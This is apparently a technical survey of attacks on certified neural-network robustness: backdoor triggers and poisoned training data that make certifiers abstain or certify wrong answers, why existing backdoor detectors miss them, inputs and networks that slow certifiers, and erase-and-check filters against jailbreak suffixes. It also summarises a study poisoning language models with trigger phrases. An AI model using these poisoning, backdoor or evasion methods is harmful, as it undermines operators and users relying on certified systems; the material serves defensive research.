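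Four of the six researchers behind the 2022 attacks worked with Mangal a year later to defend certification. They still list the runtime check with abstention as one of three meanings of "certified defence", alongside certified training and evaluation on a test set.

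## Can tampering with training make certification fail on demand?

A degradation attack fails against a complete certifier on any input for which the model's answer stays the same within twice epsilon of it, and the attacker has to work out a separate change for each input. Someone who can tamper with training can avoid both limits by planting a trigger, a pattern that sets off behaviour built into the model during training. Lorenz and colleagues planted triggers in models that work normally until an input carries the pattern, at which point certification usually fails.

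They designed two attacks. In the direct attack, the attacker trains the model. In the indirect attack, the attacker only adds a small number of mislabelled images to the victim's training data. According to the final version of their paper, poisoning 1% of the data can be enough to send every triggered input to the fallback. The detailed results below come from the earlier version, which had a different title.

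### How a model can pass every test and still contain a trigger

Older planted triggers make a model give a wrong answer that the attacker has chosen. Lorenz and colleagues only need the certificate to fail. Write t(x) for the input x with the trigger added. The attacker wants a model with these properties:

- it classifies clean inputs accurately,
- the certifier can certify most clean inputs,
- and the certifier returns 0 on t(x) for as many inputs x as possible.

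The victim doesn't notice the tampering because the model performs well on clean inputs. The attacker cares little whether the model classifies triggered inputs correctly, because the victim doesn't know the trigger and can't test it.

A small addition to the linear model from the first section gives it all of these properties. Let c be the brightness of a corner pixel, which can lie between 0 and 1 and is black (c = 0) in every genuine image. Let the margin be

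g = 2·x1 − x2 − ReLU(c − 0.5).

With epsilon = 0.2, c cannot rise above 0.2 anywhere in the perturbation set of a genuine image, so the ReLU always outputs 0 there. The genuine input (0.5, 0.2) keeps its margin of 0.8 and gets the same certificate it would get from an untampered model. If the attacker turns the corner pixel white, the ReLU outputs 0.5 and the margin falls to 0.3. The model still correctly answers A, but changes to x1 and x2 can lower the margin by 0.6, so no certificate exists.

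Even a complete certifier would find nothing wrong with this model on a test set of genuine images, because the trigger lies outside every perturbation set it checks. The same is true of the real attacks. Their trigger is a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels in the upper left corner, which changes black pixels on a handwritten digit by the full range of 1.0, while the largest epsilon in the digit experiments is 0.05. Certifying clean images at 2 epsilon, the remedy for degradation attacks, doesn't help either, because 0.1 is still far below 1.0.

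The consequences depend on when the operator runs the certifier. If the operator certifies only before deployment, the results measured on clean images don't hold for triggered ones. The model still answers on triggered images, but its answers may be wrong or easy to change. If the operator certifies at runtime, the system abstains on triggered images, so the attacker can send the fallback as many images as they can put the patch on.

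### The direct attack

The direct attack suits someone who supplies a finished model or trains one for a customer. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

α × accuracy loss + β × robustness loss + γ × trigger loss.

The accuracy loss is the standard one for classifiers. The robustness loss is CROWN-IBP, the certified training method mentioned earlier, which the attacker applies to clean images. Lorenz and colleagues had to invent the trigger loss because nobody had tried before to train a network to be uncertifiable on some inputs.

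The trigger loss uses separate score ranges like those in the first section, where a class gets a certificate if its lowest score is above every other class's highest. For a triggered image, the loss is

max(0, lowest score of the correct class − highest score of its closest rival).

Suppose that, on a triggered image of a 7, the score for 7 is at least 4.0 and the highest score any other class can reach is 3.2. The loss is 0.8, so training changes the network's weights until the two ranges overlap. Certification then fails and the loss is zero, so training stops pushing the ranges further. Without the floor at zero, the loss could fall without limit and training would break down. Because the trigger loss reaches zero quickly, the attacker can give it a large weight in the total loss without harming the results on clean images.

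Lorenz and colleagues computed the trigger loss on a perturbation set of radius epsilon / 2, half the radius at which they later tested the model, and found that this helped the effect carry over to new images.

The formula gives zero loss when the model confidently assigns a triggered image to the wrong class, because the correct class has a low score. The certifier can then certify the wrong answer. An attacker who wants correct answers without certificates can add a fourth loss that penalizes errors on triggered images.

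### The indirect attack

Many developers train on data from sources they don't control. An attacker who can add images to such a source needs no access to the training process. The attacker takes some clean images, adds the patch to each and gives each a label drawn at random from all the classes. The developer then trains on the clean and patched images together in the usual way.

Random labels reduce the margin because standard training reaches its lowest loss when the model gives each class a probability equal to how often that label occurs on similar inputs. On images with the patch, all ten labels are equally common whatever the picture shows, so the model gets the lowest loss by giving each digit a probability of 10%.

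In a standard classifier, the margin between two classes is the difference between their scores, which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the model gives the right digit 99% and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the margin is ln(0.99 / 0.0011), or about 6.8. If the patch lowers the right digit to 20%, the others get 8.9% each and the margin is 0.8. The answer is still right, but a small change is enough to overturn it. If every digit gets 10%, the margin is zero.

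MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a poison rate of 1% is 600 images, or about six for each combination of a digit and a random label. The attacker has to alter few images, but a person who looked through the data could find them, because nine out of ten have a wrong label and all have a white square in the same corner.

Even fewer poisoned images may be enough. In a separate test with ordinary training and a radius of 0.02, the certifier certified 88.3% of triggered digits on an untouched model. Poisoning 0.5% of the training data, about 300 images, cut this to 8.9%. Poisoning 1% cut it to 3.5%, and poisoning more made little further difference. However, the main experiment gives 15.6% for what should be the same setting as the 1% test. Results seem to vary by ten points or more between trained models, so small differences in the tables below mean little.

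Language models are open to a similar attack, although no certifier is involved. In 2025 Anthropic trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of all four sizes learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. If image classifiers behave the same way, a poisoning rate such as 1% overstates what an attacker would need against a large training set. Nobody appears to have tested this for attacks on certification.

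### Results on handwritten digits

Lorenz and colleagues trained networks with four fully connected layers on MNIST, with a separate model for each radius from 0.01 to 0.05. They used CROWN in its most precise setting to measure the share of predictions on the whole test set that get a certificate. Certified predictions count even if they are wrong, so this share can be higher than the accuracy.

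Each cell in the table gives the share of clean digits with a certificate, then the share of triggered digits with one, all on attacked models. The last column averages over the models for the different radii.

| Attack and training | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Accuracy on triggered digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 98.1 → 61.5 | 97.1 → 14.6 | 96.3 → 17.0 | 95.6 → 10.5 | 94.4 → 20.5 | 46.9 |
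| Direct, with the added accuracy loss | 98.1 → 95.7 | not reported | 95.7 → 7.8 | not reported | 94.1 → 0.0 | 98.6 |
| Indirect, ordinary training | 97.0 → 53.6 | 86.6 → 15.6 | 46.8 → 1.4 | 13.7 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.0 | 29.3 |
| Indirect, adversarial training | 97.7 → 49.9 | 91.5 → 15.7 | 66.0 → 2.6 | 28.8 → 0.0 | 6.7 → 0.0 | 30.9 |
| Indirect, certified training | 98.4 → 49.2 | 97.2 → 33.8 | 96.3 → 45.9 | 95.6 → 84.7 | 94.8 → 93.6 | 8.8 |

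On untouched models, the patch barely changes the share of digits certified. At 0.02 under certified training, for example, the share was 97.2% with the patch and 97.3% without it. The attacked models also look normal on clean digits, with accuracy between 98.4% and 98.8% and a share of digits certified at most six percentage points below that of untouched models.

The second row comes closest to a pure availability attack. The models classify 98.6% of triggered digits correctly, but at a radius of 0.05 none of them gets a certificate, while 94.1% of clean digits do. Adding the accuracy loss also lowers the share of certificates at 0.03 and 0.05, possibly because it removes the certified wrong answers that the trigger loss ignores. At 0.01, the attack has almost no effect. Lorenz and colleagues explain that a model that must be confident about a triggered digit will also be fairly confident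 very close to it.

The zeros in the ordinary and adversarial rows exaggerate the attack's effect. At 0.04 and 0.05, those models had certificates for at most 28.8% of clean digits, so an operator who required a certificate at those radii would never have used them. The results at 0.02 are a fairer test. At that radius, the system would abstain on 13.4% of clean digits and 84.4% of triggered ones after ordinary training, and on 2.8% and 66.2% after certified training.

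### Traffic signs, a larger network and a second certifier

The German traffic sign benchmark (GTSRB) contains colour photographs of 43 kinds of sign. Lorenz and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers on it, and used only the indirect attack, with 1% of the data poisoned. The radii are smaller because traffic signs are harder to classify and certify. A radius of 0.005 is slightly more than one of the 255 brightness levels.

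| Training | Radius | Untouched model, clean signs | Attacked model, clean signs | Attacked model, triggered signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.005 | 46.7% | 38.4% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | 0.005 | 62.5% | 56.4% | 17.5% |
| Certified | 0.005 | 83.2% | 82.2% | 40.8% |
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 18.7% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial | 0.01 | 40.1% | 32.0% | 9.3% |
| Certified | 0.01 | 73.4% | 73.5% | 32.2% |

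Operators who rely on certificates would probably choose certified training, since it gives the highest certification rates on clean signs. At 0.005, the trigger cuts the share of signs with a certificate from 83% to 41%, so the abstention rate rises from about 17% to 59%.

The attack is also easiest to hide in models with certified training, where clean results change by at most one point. With the other two kinds of training, it lowers the share of clean signs with a certificate by six to eight points. Lorenz and colleagues call this drop slight, but at 0.01 it removes two fifths of the certificates of the model with ordinary training. Even so, a victim could notice the drop only by comparing the model with one trained on clean data.

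The results are weaker for the network with six convolutional layers and adversarial training, mainly because the certifier works poorly on it. At 0.01 it certified no signs, clean or triggered. At 0.005 it certified 20% of clean signs and 10% of triggered ones, and at 0.003 it certified 50% and 32%. Lorenz and colleagues correctly conclude that the attack still works on larger networks, but these models are a poor test of the threat because an operator is unlikely to deploy a certified system that abstains on half of its ordinary inputs.

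To test whether the attack depends on the certifier, they certified the digit models again with DeepPoly. At 0.02, the shares of triggered digits with a certificate were 15.9%, 15.8% and 33.8%, compared with 15.6%, 15.7% and 33.8% under CROWN. The results agree closely because the two methods are closely related, so they add little independent evidence. A complete certifier would be a better test. It would certify any triggered inputs that fail only because the bounds are loose, but not those where the random labels have moved a decision boundary close to the input. The earlier version of the paper includes no such test, so it doesn't separate the two causes.

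### When the trigger produces certified wrong answers

The indirect attack stops working as an availability attack when the victim uses certified training with a large radius. On digits, 84.7% of triggered images still had a certificate at a radius of 0.04, and 93.6% at 0.05. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that certified training favors wide margins so strongly that, when the labels carry no information, the model predicts the same arbitrary class throughout the perturbation set.

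This does not help the operator. Averaged over the five radii, these models classified 8.8% of triggered digits correctly, about as well as a model that always gives the same answer. Even if all the correct answers had come from the model trained at 0.05, that model would have been right on at most 44% of triggered digits, so more than half of its certificates must be for wrong answers. A system with a runtime check would return those wrong answers as certified.

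As with the Shadow Attack, the certificates are valid but don't cover the genuine image, because the patch changes it by far more than epsilon. The attack fails to reduce availability but compromises integrity instead, which is worse for many systems.

The radii in these tests are also small. The largest is 0.05, half the value that both Raghunathan and colleagues and Tjeng and colleagues used on the same digits. If the trend continues, a victim who uses certified training at 0.1 would see few extra abstentions from the indirect attack, but many certified errors. The direct attack showed no such recovery, and with the added accuracy loss it became more effective as the radius grew.

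### Why existing backdoor defences fail

Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences developed against triggers that cause a chosen wrong answer, but none solved the problem.

Fine-pruning assumes that a trigger uses units that stay inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs a small set of clean images through the network, removes the least active units and retrains briefly on the same images. On fully connected networks, Lorenz and colleagues pruned the 128-unit layer just before the output. They used ordinary training, the indirect attack and a radius of 0.02.

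| Share of units removed | Clean accuracy | Clean digits with a certificate | Triggered accuracy | Triggered digits with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 86.6% | 29.3% | 15.6% |
| 25% | 98.5% | 87.5% | 25.2% | 36.3% |
| 50% | 98.3% | 89.0% | 36.4% | 31.8% |
| 75% | 97.8% | 90.8% | 63.6% | 38.0% |

Pruning helps somewhat and barely reduces clean accuracy. But after the defender removes 96 of the 128 units, the system still abstains on 62% of triggered digits and only 9% of clean ones. The attack probably survives because it doesn't need special units. It can lower a margin just by making the units that normally recognise a digit respond less clearly, and a defender can't remove those without harming the model.

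Neural Cleanse looks for the class that a trigger targets. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that moves every clean image into that class. An ordinary trigger makes its target class unusually easy to reach, because adding the trigger is enough. With random labels, the trigger doesn't lead to any particular class, so no class stood out in the search. The later stages of the method, which remove the trigger, depend on finding its pattern, so they could not begin.

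Trojan network detection reconstructs an input that activates the network's units unusually strongly, compares its class scores with those of a clean input, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. On the attacked model, all the scores changed by similar amounts, and the method raised no alarm.

Both detectors look for a preference for one class, which this attack doesn't create. A detector for this attack would have to search for a pattern that lowers the margin on many images. An attacker could respond with a trigger that is harder to find, and there may be no general defense. Cryptographers have proved that, for some simple kinds of network, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with the full weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, and it concerns backdoors that change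 answers. It doesn't cover the certified networks discussed here, but it is a reason not to trust a model merely because detectors find nothing.

### Poisoning smoothed classifiers

Lorenz and colleagues tested only certifiers that compute bounds, but they expect that an attacker could plant similar triggers in models that use randomised smoothing. The noise would not hide such a trigger from the model. With noise of σ = 0.5, the average of 16 pixels has a standard deviation of 0.125, so a white 16-pixel patch on a black corner stands out by eight standard deviations. A network that has learned random labels for the patch would probably split its votes among several classes, and the certifier would abstain.

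In *How Robust Are Randomized Smoothing Based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2021), Mehra and colleagues attack smoothing without a trigger by altering training images to shrink the average certified radius of one whole class. Unlike the white patches, these alterations are too small to notice, and the labels stay correct, so a person inspecting the data would find nothing obviously wrong.

The attacker wants the changes to the training data that give the smallest average radius, but that radius depends on the model the victim will train on the altered data. The attacker therefore has to solve the training problem inside the attack. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the average radius of the targeted class by more than 30%. It worked even when the victim used training methods designed to produce large radii, and the same poisoned data also harmed networks with other architectures.

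A 30% loss of certified radius can produce many abstentions or very few, depending on the radius the operator requires. If the system requires 0.5, a photograph whose radius falls from 0.7 to 0.49 loses its certificate, while one whose radius falls from 1.0 to 0.7 keeps it. But the second photograph is now easier to attack at run time, because an attacker needs to move it by only about 0.2 to force an abstention, down from 0.5.

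Unlike a planted trigger, this attack affects clean inputs, so a test before deployment can reveal it. But the tester has to check each class separately, because if ten classes have similar radii, a 30% loss in one lowers the overall average by only about 3%. The attacker also can't switch the effect on and off, and it applies to every input of the class, whoever sends it.

### Can a certificate cover the training data as well?

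The certificates discussed so far take the trained model as given. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that operators would also need proofs against tampering with the training data. Several researchers have worked on such proofs since 2024.

*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to remove small distortions from the images before training. Against seven attacks that alter a small share of the images, such as 1%, this reduced the success rate to 0–16%. Those attacks try to make the model misclassify a chosen input, so the results don't show whether the method would protect certified radii. It looks better suited to the small distortions that Mehra and colleagues use than to the indirect trigger attack, since removing noise from an image doesn't correct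 a wrong label.

A more ambitious approach is to prove that no permitted change to the training data could have altered the prediction. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) presented *FullCert*, which they call the first certifier with sound, deterministic bounds against tampering with both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. It starts with limits on how far an attacker could have changed the training data, uses them to compute a range for each weight after training, and then computes a range for the model's scores.

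Certifying a network is much harder when an attacker may have changed its training data. In ordinary certification the weights are known, so a weighted sum is linear in the unknown inputs. If the training data may have changed, the weights are unknown too, and the certifier has to bound products of two unknown numbers. Training also repeats the calculation for many steps, so errors in the bounds accumulate. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) represents the training steps as mixed-integer bilinear programs, which are optimisation problems that can include these products directly. The bounds are tighter but take more computation.

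Such a certificate would make planted wrong answers detectable, because the system would return an answer only if no permitted poisoning could have changed it. It would not prevent abstentions, though, and the wide ranges that come from unknown weights make abstentions more common even without an attack.

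## Can an attacker make the certifier itself run longer?

The attacks described so far prevent the certifier from issuing a certificate. An attacker could also try to make the certifier run much longer, which would tie up the operator's machines even if a certificate eventually arrived. An attacker who supplies the network can design it to be slow to certify, but one who can only send inputs has to work with the network the operator chose.

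Nobody appears to have published an attack in which someone who can only send inputs makes a certifier run longer. To demonstrate one, researchers would need to alter an input to a fixed network and measure a longer certification time. Similar experiments exist for ordinary networks without certifiers, but apparently not for branch and bound, adaptive smoothing or certified filters for language models. The threat is an inference from running times on ordinary inputs, networks that researchers designed to be hard to certify, and the number of model runs a method needs.

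The inference applies only to methods that stop early on easy inputs. Interval bounds, Lipschitz networks and smoothing with a fixed number of samples do nearly the same amount of work on every input, so an attacker can't slow them down through the choice of input.

### How a changed input could multiply the work

An invented network from the section on bounds and search shows how this could happen. It has k inputs, and its margin is

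M = 0.2 + the sum over all i of (ReLU(xᵢ) − 0.5xᵢ).

Suppose epsilon is 1 and every xᵢ in a genuine input is 1.2. Each xᵢ then stays between 0.2 and 2.2 throughout the perturbation set, so every ReLU is stable and adds 0.5xᵢ to the margin. The lowest margin is 0.2 + 0.1k, and one bound computation proves it.

An attacker lowers every xᵢ by 1, to 0.2. The ranges become −0.8 to 1.2, so all k units are unstable. A certifier that chooses its lines by the quick rule uses slope 1 and loses 0.4 on every unit it has not split. One unsplit unit is enough to lower the bound to −0.2, so the certifier again has to split all k units. With k = 20, the certification time rises from a millisecond to about 17 minutes.

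This network's margin never falls below 0.2, so the altered input is as robust as the genuine one and the certifier will eventually certify it. Training a model to be robust at 2 epsilon, the remedy for degradation attacks, would therefore not prevent the delay. But a certifier that searched for a good slope would still finish immediately, so whether a similar attack would work on a trained network depends on how loose the certifier's bounds are around the inputs an attacker can reach.

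### Five measurements of difficulty

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, studied what makes certification slow. Existing test problems are poorly suited to this because nobody knows whether the hardest ones are robust. If every certifier times out and none finds a counterexample, the organisers of VNN-COMP count the problem as robust. The researchers therefore wrote a program, VeriStress-GT, that generates networks and inputs that are robust by construction and has settings that make the proof harder without changing the right answer.

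VeriStress-GT describes each problem with five measurements, called the problem's Difficulty Profile. The table gives these measurements for the invented network with k = 20. The table's figures are exact, whereas VeriStress-GT estimates most of the measurements from sample points in the perturbation set.

| Measurement | Definition | Genuine input | Altered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest margin | Smallest margin in the perturbation set | 2.2 | 0.2 |
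| Interval gap | (Lowest margin − interval bound) / lowest margin | 9 | 60 |
| Unstable share | Share of ReLUs that are unstable | 0% | 100% |
| Local complexity | Logarithm of the number of different slopes the margin has in the set | 0 (one slope) | 13.9 (about a million slopes) |
| Effective directions | Number of input values that the margin depends on, giving less weight to weak effects | 20 | 20 |

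All five depend on the perturbation set around one input, so an attacker can in principle change any of them without modifying the network. In this example, changing the input changes four of them. The effective directions stay the same because the margin depends equally on all 20 values at both inputs.

An older experiment by Tjeng and colleagues shows how much a certifier benefits from restricting the input to a small region. When their program computed the ranges of the units without this restriction, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 58, and the average search grew from 2 nodes to 650. Moving an input by epsilon is a far smaller change, but it still changes the region, and with it the number of units that the certifier can treat as stable.

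No single measurement predicts a timeout. Troxell and colleagues found that the unstable share made little difference when the margin depended on few directions. They also built networks with one slope near the input and almost no effective directions, which are simple by those two measurements, but the certifiers still slowed down or timed out as the interval gap grew. In an older set of image problems, the seven with more than 1,000 effective directions were among the hardest, and at most two of the five certifiers could certify each of them. Troxell and colleagues don't claim that their profile fully explains running times.

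A larger network does not necessarily take much longer to certify. In one family of test networks, the first layers map every input in the perturbation set to the same values, so the outputs of the later layers don't vary either. Troxell and colleagues added up to 50 wide layers after that point, and the four certifiers that could process these networks still solved every problem in 4 to 6 seconds on average.

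### Slow networks

An attacker who supplies the network can choose its weights, which gives them far more ways to slow down the certifier. The clearest example in VeriStress-GT is MEAP (mutually exclusive activation patterns), which pairs ReLUs so that each one is unstable but at least one in every pair is always active.

The two units in a pair have inputs z₁ = x + 0.1 and z₂ = −x + 0.1, where x can be anything from −1 to 1. Each input can be positive or negative, so both units are unstable. But z₁ + z₂ is always 0.2, so the larger input is at least 0.1. The network takes the larger output in each pair. The correct class's score is the smallest of these results, and every other class scores zero. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 for every possible input.

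A certifier that bounds each unit separately does not rule out the impossible case in which both outputs are 0. It computes that each output lies between 0 and 1.1 and gets a lower bound of 0, so it then has to split units or find tighter bounds. Troxell and colleagues used up to 128 pairs of units like this.

They ran five leading certifiers on these and other problems with a limit of 600 seconds each. The table gives the number of correct answers and the average time. Every problem is robust, so the correct answer is always a certificate.

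| Certifier | Paired units (14 problems) | Near the exact radius (31 problems) | Sharp corners (22 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 13 (70 s) | 19 (242 s) | 19 (170 s) |
| Marabou | 2 (508 s) | 19 (229 s) | 12 (274 s) |
| NeuralSAT | 6 (510 s) | 27 (127 s) | 19 (161 s) |
| PyRAT | 14 (21 s) | 19 (99 s) | 19 (94 s) |
| nnenum | not supported | 24 (136 s) | not supported |

The averages count a timeout as 600 seconds but leave out errors and inconclusive answers, which makes certifiers that give up early look faster. The researchers also used a server with 32 processor cores, while α,β-CROWN usually runs on graphics cards, so its times here are probably longer than an operator would see.

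The certifiers have different weaknesses. PyRAT solved all the paired-unit problems in 21 seconds on average, while Marabou timed out on most of them. NeuralSAT solved eight more of the problems near the exact radius than PyRAT did. A supplier who wants to slow an operator down therefore has to know which certifier the operator uses, or build in several kinds of difficulty. All five tools are public, so the supplier can test the network on each.

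A test before deployment would easily reveal a network that is slow to certify on every input. The supplier could avoid detection by making the slowness depend on a trigger, such as the white corner patch that Lorenz and colleagues used. An offset could keep a group of units stable until the patch appears, then vanish and leave them all unstable. This follows from the arithmetic of the ReLU, but nobody appears to have built such a network.

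*Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a malicious model supplier who benefits from slow certification without making it slower. In federated training, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and send back the results. The defender certifies a set of inputs and uses the certified accuracy or average certified loss to detect a tampered model. The attacker exploits the slowness of certification by tuning the model until these figures look normal. This didn't work for attackers who wanted to plant a backdoor, because the tuning destroyed it and left a robust model.

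### Inputs near the edge of the safe region

An attacker who can't change the network can still move an input closer to inputs that get a different answer. The problems "near the exact radius" in the table test how much this matters. For a small network, Troxell and colleagues first compute R, the exact distance from the input to the nearest one with a different answer, using the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues. They then run the certifiers at a radius just below R, such as 0.99R or 0.999R. A proof exists, but the margin is close to zero somewhere within that radius, so the bounds have to be nearly exact. α,β-CROWN failed on 12 of the 31 problems, even though the networks had only 50 inputs and two hidden layers of at most 100 units.

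Another experiment by Troxell and colleagues is closer to what an attacker would do, because it chooses an input for a network that already exists. They take a network with a polynomial instead of ReLUs, find a point where its answer changes, and use a point 0.02 away as the input. The certifier then has to prove robustness up to a radius slightly smaller than 0.02. The table shows how α,β-CROWN performed, with a limit of 300 seconds, as the gap between the radius and 0.02 shrank.

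| Gap | Inputs certified | Timeouts | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 of 5 | 0 | 8 s |
| 0.001 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 67 s |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 4 | 249 s |

The certified inputs took about 7 or 8 seconds each, whatever the gap. The average rose only because more inputs reached the five-minute limit, not because inputs near the edge became gradually slower.

The test used only five inputs per row, and the researchers changed the radius rather than moving a genuine input. The right answers are also less certain here than in the other problems, because they rest on a numerical search from 50 starting points rather than a proof that every point within the radius gets the same answer. If the search missed a counterexample, a timeout could mean something different from what the researchers assume.

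Suppose an attacker wants to do the same to a genuine input whose distance R is 1.3 epsilon. Moving it slightly less than 0.3 epsilon towards the nearest different answer leaves the new input just over epsilon away, so a certificate still exists but is hard to find. If the attacker moves it slightly further, no certificate exists, which makes this a degradation attack. An attacker who can slow the certifier in this way can therefore nearly always make the system abstain as well, so the only reason to slow it is to use up computation.

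The attacker's input doesn't have to be exactly on the edge, because inputs slightly beyond it can also be slow. To reject an input quickly, a certifier needs a counterexample. Tjeng and colleagues found that projected gradient descent was far more likely to miss one when the nearest was almost epsilon away from the input. A complete certifier then has to find it by splitting the problem.

Loose bounds widen the slow region further. A certifier has to search whenever its first bound fails but the input is robust. On the networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested, the fast methods proved less than half of the true radius. If that is typical, inputs with R between epsilon and 2 epsilon already require a search, and an attacker who can lower R by epsilon could push inputs with R up to 3 epsilon into the same region. Certified training makes the first bound succeed much more often, so the region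 should be narrower for networks an operator would actually certify. Nobody seems to have studied how narrow it is with an attacker in mind.

Certifiers can also give wrong answers when the radius being checked is close to the exact one. At 99.9% of the exact radius, several reported counterexamples that don't exist. Over all 225 problems, Marabou did this five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once, mostly because of rounding tolerances. In a live system these errors would lead to abstentions. While testing networks that were not robust, the researchers also found a bug that made one popular certifier issue false certificates. When an input could fail in several ways, the program sometimes reported only the last one it checked. The developers have since fixed the bug.

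### Several certifiers in a row

A common way to save time is to try a fast certifier first and pass only the difficult inputs to a slower, tighter one. This makes the running time depend on the input even when each certifier's own time is predictable.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports how the average running time of such a sequence changes with the radius. At an intermediate radius of 0.15, the average rose because more inputs were borderline and the fast certifier failed on them. At 0.25, it fell because many inputs were clearly not robust, and the system rejected these as soon as it found one class that an attacker could reach.

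These measurements vary the radius, but an attacker who moves an input at a fixed radius also changes how far the input is from the edge. The attacker would aim for the middle, where the fast certifier fails and no counterexample turns up. For some inputs, the attacker would need only a small change that defeats the fast certifier, and the slower one would then certify them.

### Choosing slow inputs instead of creating them

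An attacker may not need to alter any images to make the certifier run longer. When Ladner and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it had no answer for 658 of them after 1,000 seconds. Anyone with a copy of the network and the certifier could find such images with the same test and send them repeatedly to a live service. An attacker without a copy could send ordinary images and keep the ones with the slowest responses, provided that response time reflects the certifier's running time.

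The 658 slow images already add about 66 seconds to the average for the whole test set. Sending only those images would therefore raise the average time per request by a factor of at most 15, and by less if the other images also take long. Networks that are easier to certify have fewer slow inputs, but each one exceeds the average by more. Tjeng and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units at a radius of 8/255. Their certifier took about 15 seconds per image on average and reached its 1,200-second limit on only 0.31% of the images. An attacker who sent one of those images would make the certifier run for almost 80 times the average.

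This is a stronger basis for concern than the constructed networks, because the images and their running times are real. It doesn't demonstrate an attack, though, because the tests ran offline and nobody repeatedly sent the slow images to a running service. The attack would fail if the operator set a much shorter time limit, but many of the images that ran out of time would then go to the fallback.

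### Adaptive smoothing near the threshold

With adaptive smoothing, the number of model runs depends on how close the true vote share p is to the threshold t. After n runs, the observed share typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). To distinguish p from t with 99.9% confidence, the distance between them has to be about 3.09 times as large as this. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 3.09² × p(1 − p) / (p − t)².

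This example uses a threshold of 0.9, which corresponds to a certified radius of 1.28σ, and an image with a vote share of 0.95. The last column uses the formula of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter to give the smallest distance an attacker could move the image to reach each vote share.

| Vote share | Runs needed | Smallest possible move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 180 | none |
| 0.92 | 1,800 | 0.24σ |
| 0.91 | 7,800 | 0.30σ |
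| 0.905 | 33,000 | 0.33σ |
| 0.901 | 850,000 | 0.36σ |
| 0.89 | 9,300 | 0.42σ |
| 0.85 | 490 | 0.61σ |

With σ = 0.5, moving the image by 0.17 could raise the number of runs from 180 to 33,000. Raising every colour value in a 224 × 224 pixel photograph by one step moves it about nine times as far. A real classifier usually reacts less than in this worst case, so the attacker would have to move the image further.

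The formula is an approximation and understates the number of runs, because at the stated n the observed share falls short of what the certifier needs about half the time, and methods that check the votes repeatedly have to be more conservative. Voráček's measurements still agree with the inverse-square rule. His doubling intervals needed 21,513 runs on average to estimate the vote share to within a range of 0.03, 49,198 for 0.02, and four times that number for 0.01.

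The attacker has to be fairly precise, because an image that falls well below the threshold leads to a quick abstention. In the table, the number of runs stays above 7,800 only for moves between about 0.30σ and 0.42σ. Finding a spot in this window takes thousands of runs on the attacker's own copy of the model, since the attacker faces the same statistical problem as the certifier. But the attacker needs to do this search only once and can then send the image repeatedly, and the certifier draws new noisy copies each time. An attacker without a copy of the model could look for the images that take longest to get an answer, as with branch and bound.

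A cap on the number of runs limits the damage per request. In the staged procedure of Horváth and colleagues, the cap is about 27 times the average of 4,900 runs in the earlier example, so an attacker couldn't increase the average number of runs per input by more than that factor.

Horváth and colleagues also save time when they average the scores of several networks. They run the first few on each noisy copy and skip the rest if those agree on the class. With ten networks, two of which always ran, this cut certification time by a factor of 3.25. An attacker who alters an image so that the first two networks often disagree on its noisy copies would cancel much of that saving.

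The larger the average saving, the more an attacker can take away. The most efficient combination in the paper, with ten networks and a radius of 0.25, certified inputs 67 times faster than the fixed procedure. An input that reached the last batch and needed all ten networks would take almost 90 times the average computation. The saving is also hard to predict for a new model. When Voráček retrained the same kind of network and repeated his test at a radius of 0.5, the average for the betting method rose from 531 runs to 2,206 without any attack.

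### Certified filters for language models

A language model can refuse harmful requests, but attackers have found strings of text that make it comply when added to a request. Operators often use a second model, a safety filter, to label each prompt harmful or harmless before the main model answers. The added text can fool the filter too.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed erase-and-check, a filter with a guarantee. It deletes parts of the prompt, runs a safety filter on the original and every shortened version, and labels the prompt harmful if the safety filter flags any of them.

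Suppose the filter classifies a request P as harmful, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end. One of the shortened versions the filter checks is exactly P, so it rejects the prompt whatever the attacker added. The guarantee covers only harmful prompts. A harmless prompt has to pass every check, and each additional check is another chance for a false alarm.

The number of calls to the filter depends on which attacks the operator wants to cover and on the length of the prompt.

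| Added text | Versions to check | Calls for 100 tokens | Calls for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | One for each possible length of the ending | 21 | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | One for each possible block | 1,811 | 19,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens, anywhere | One for each possible set of tokens | 166,751 | about 167 million |

If each call takes a hundredth of a second, checking the 100-token prompt takes 0.2 seconds with the first kind of protection, 18 seconds with the second and about 28 minutes with the third. Checking a 1,000-token prompt with the third would take 19 days.

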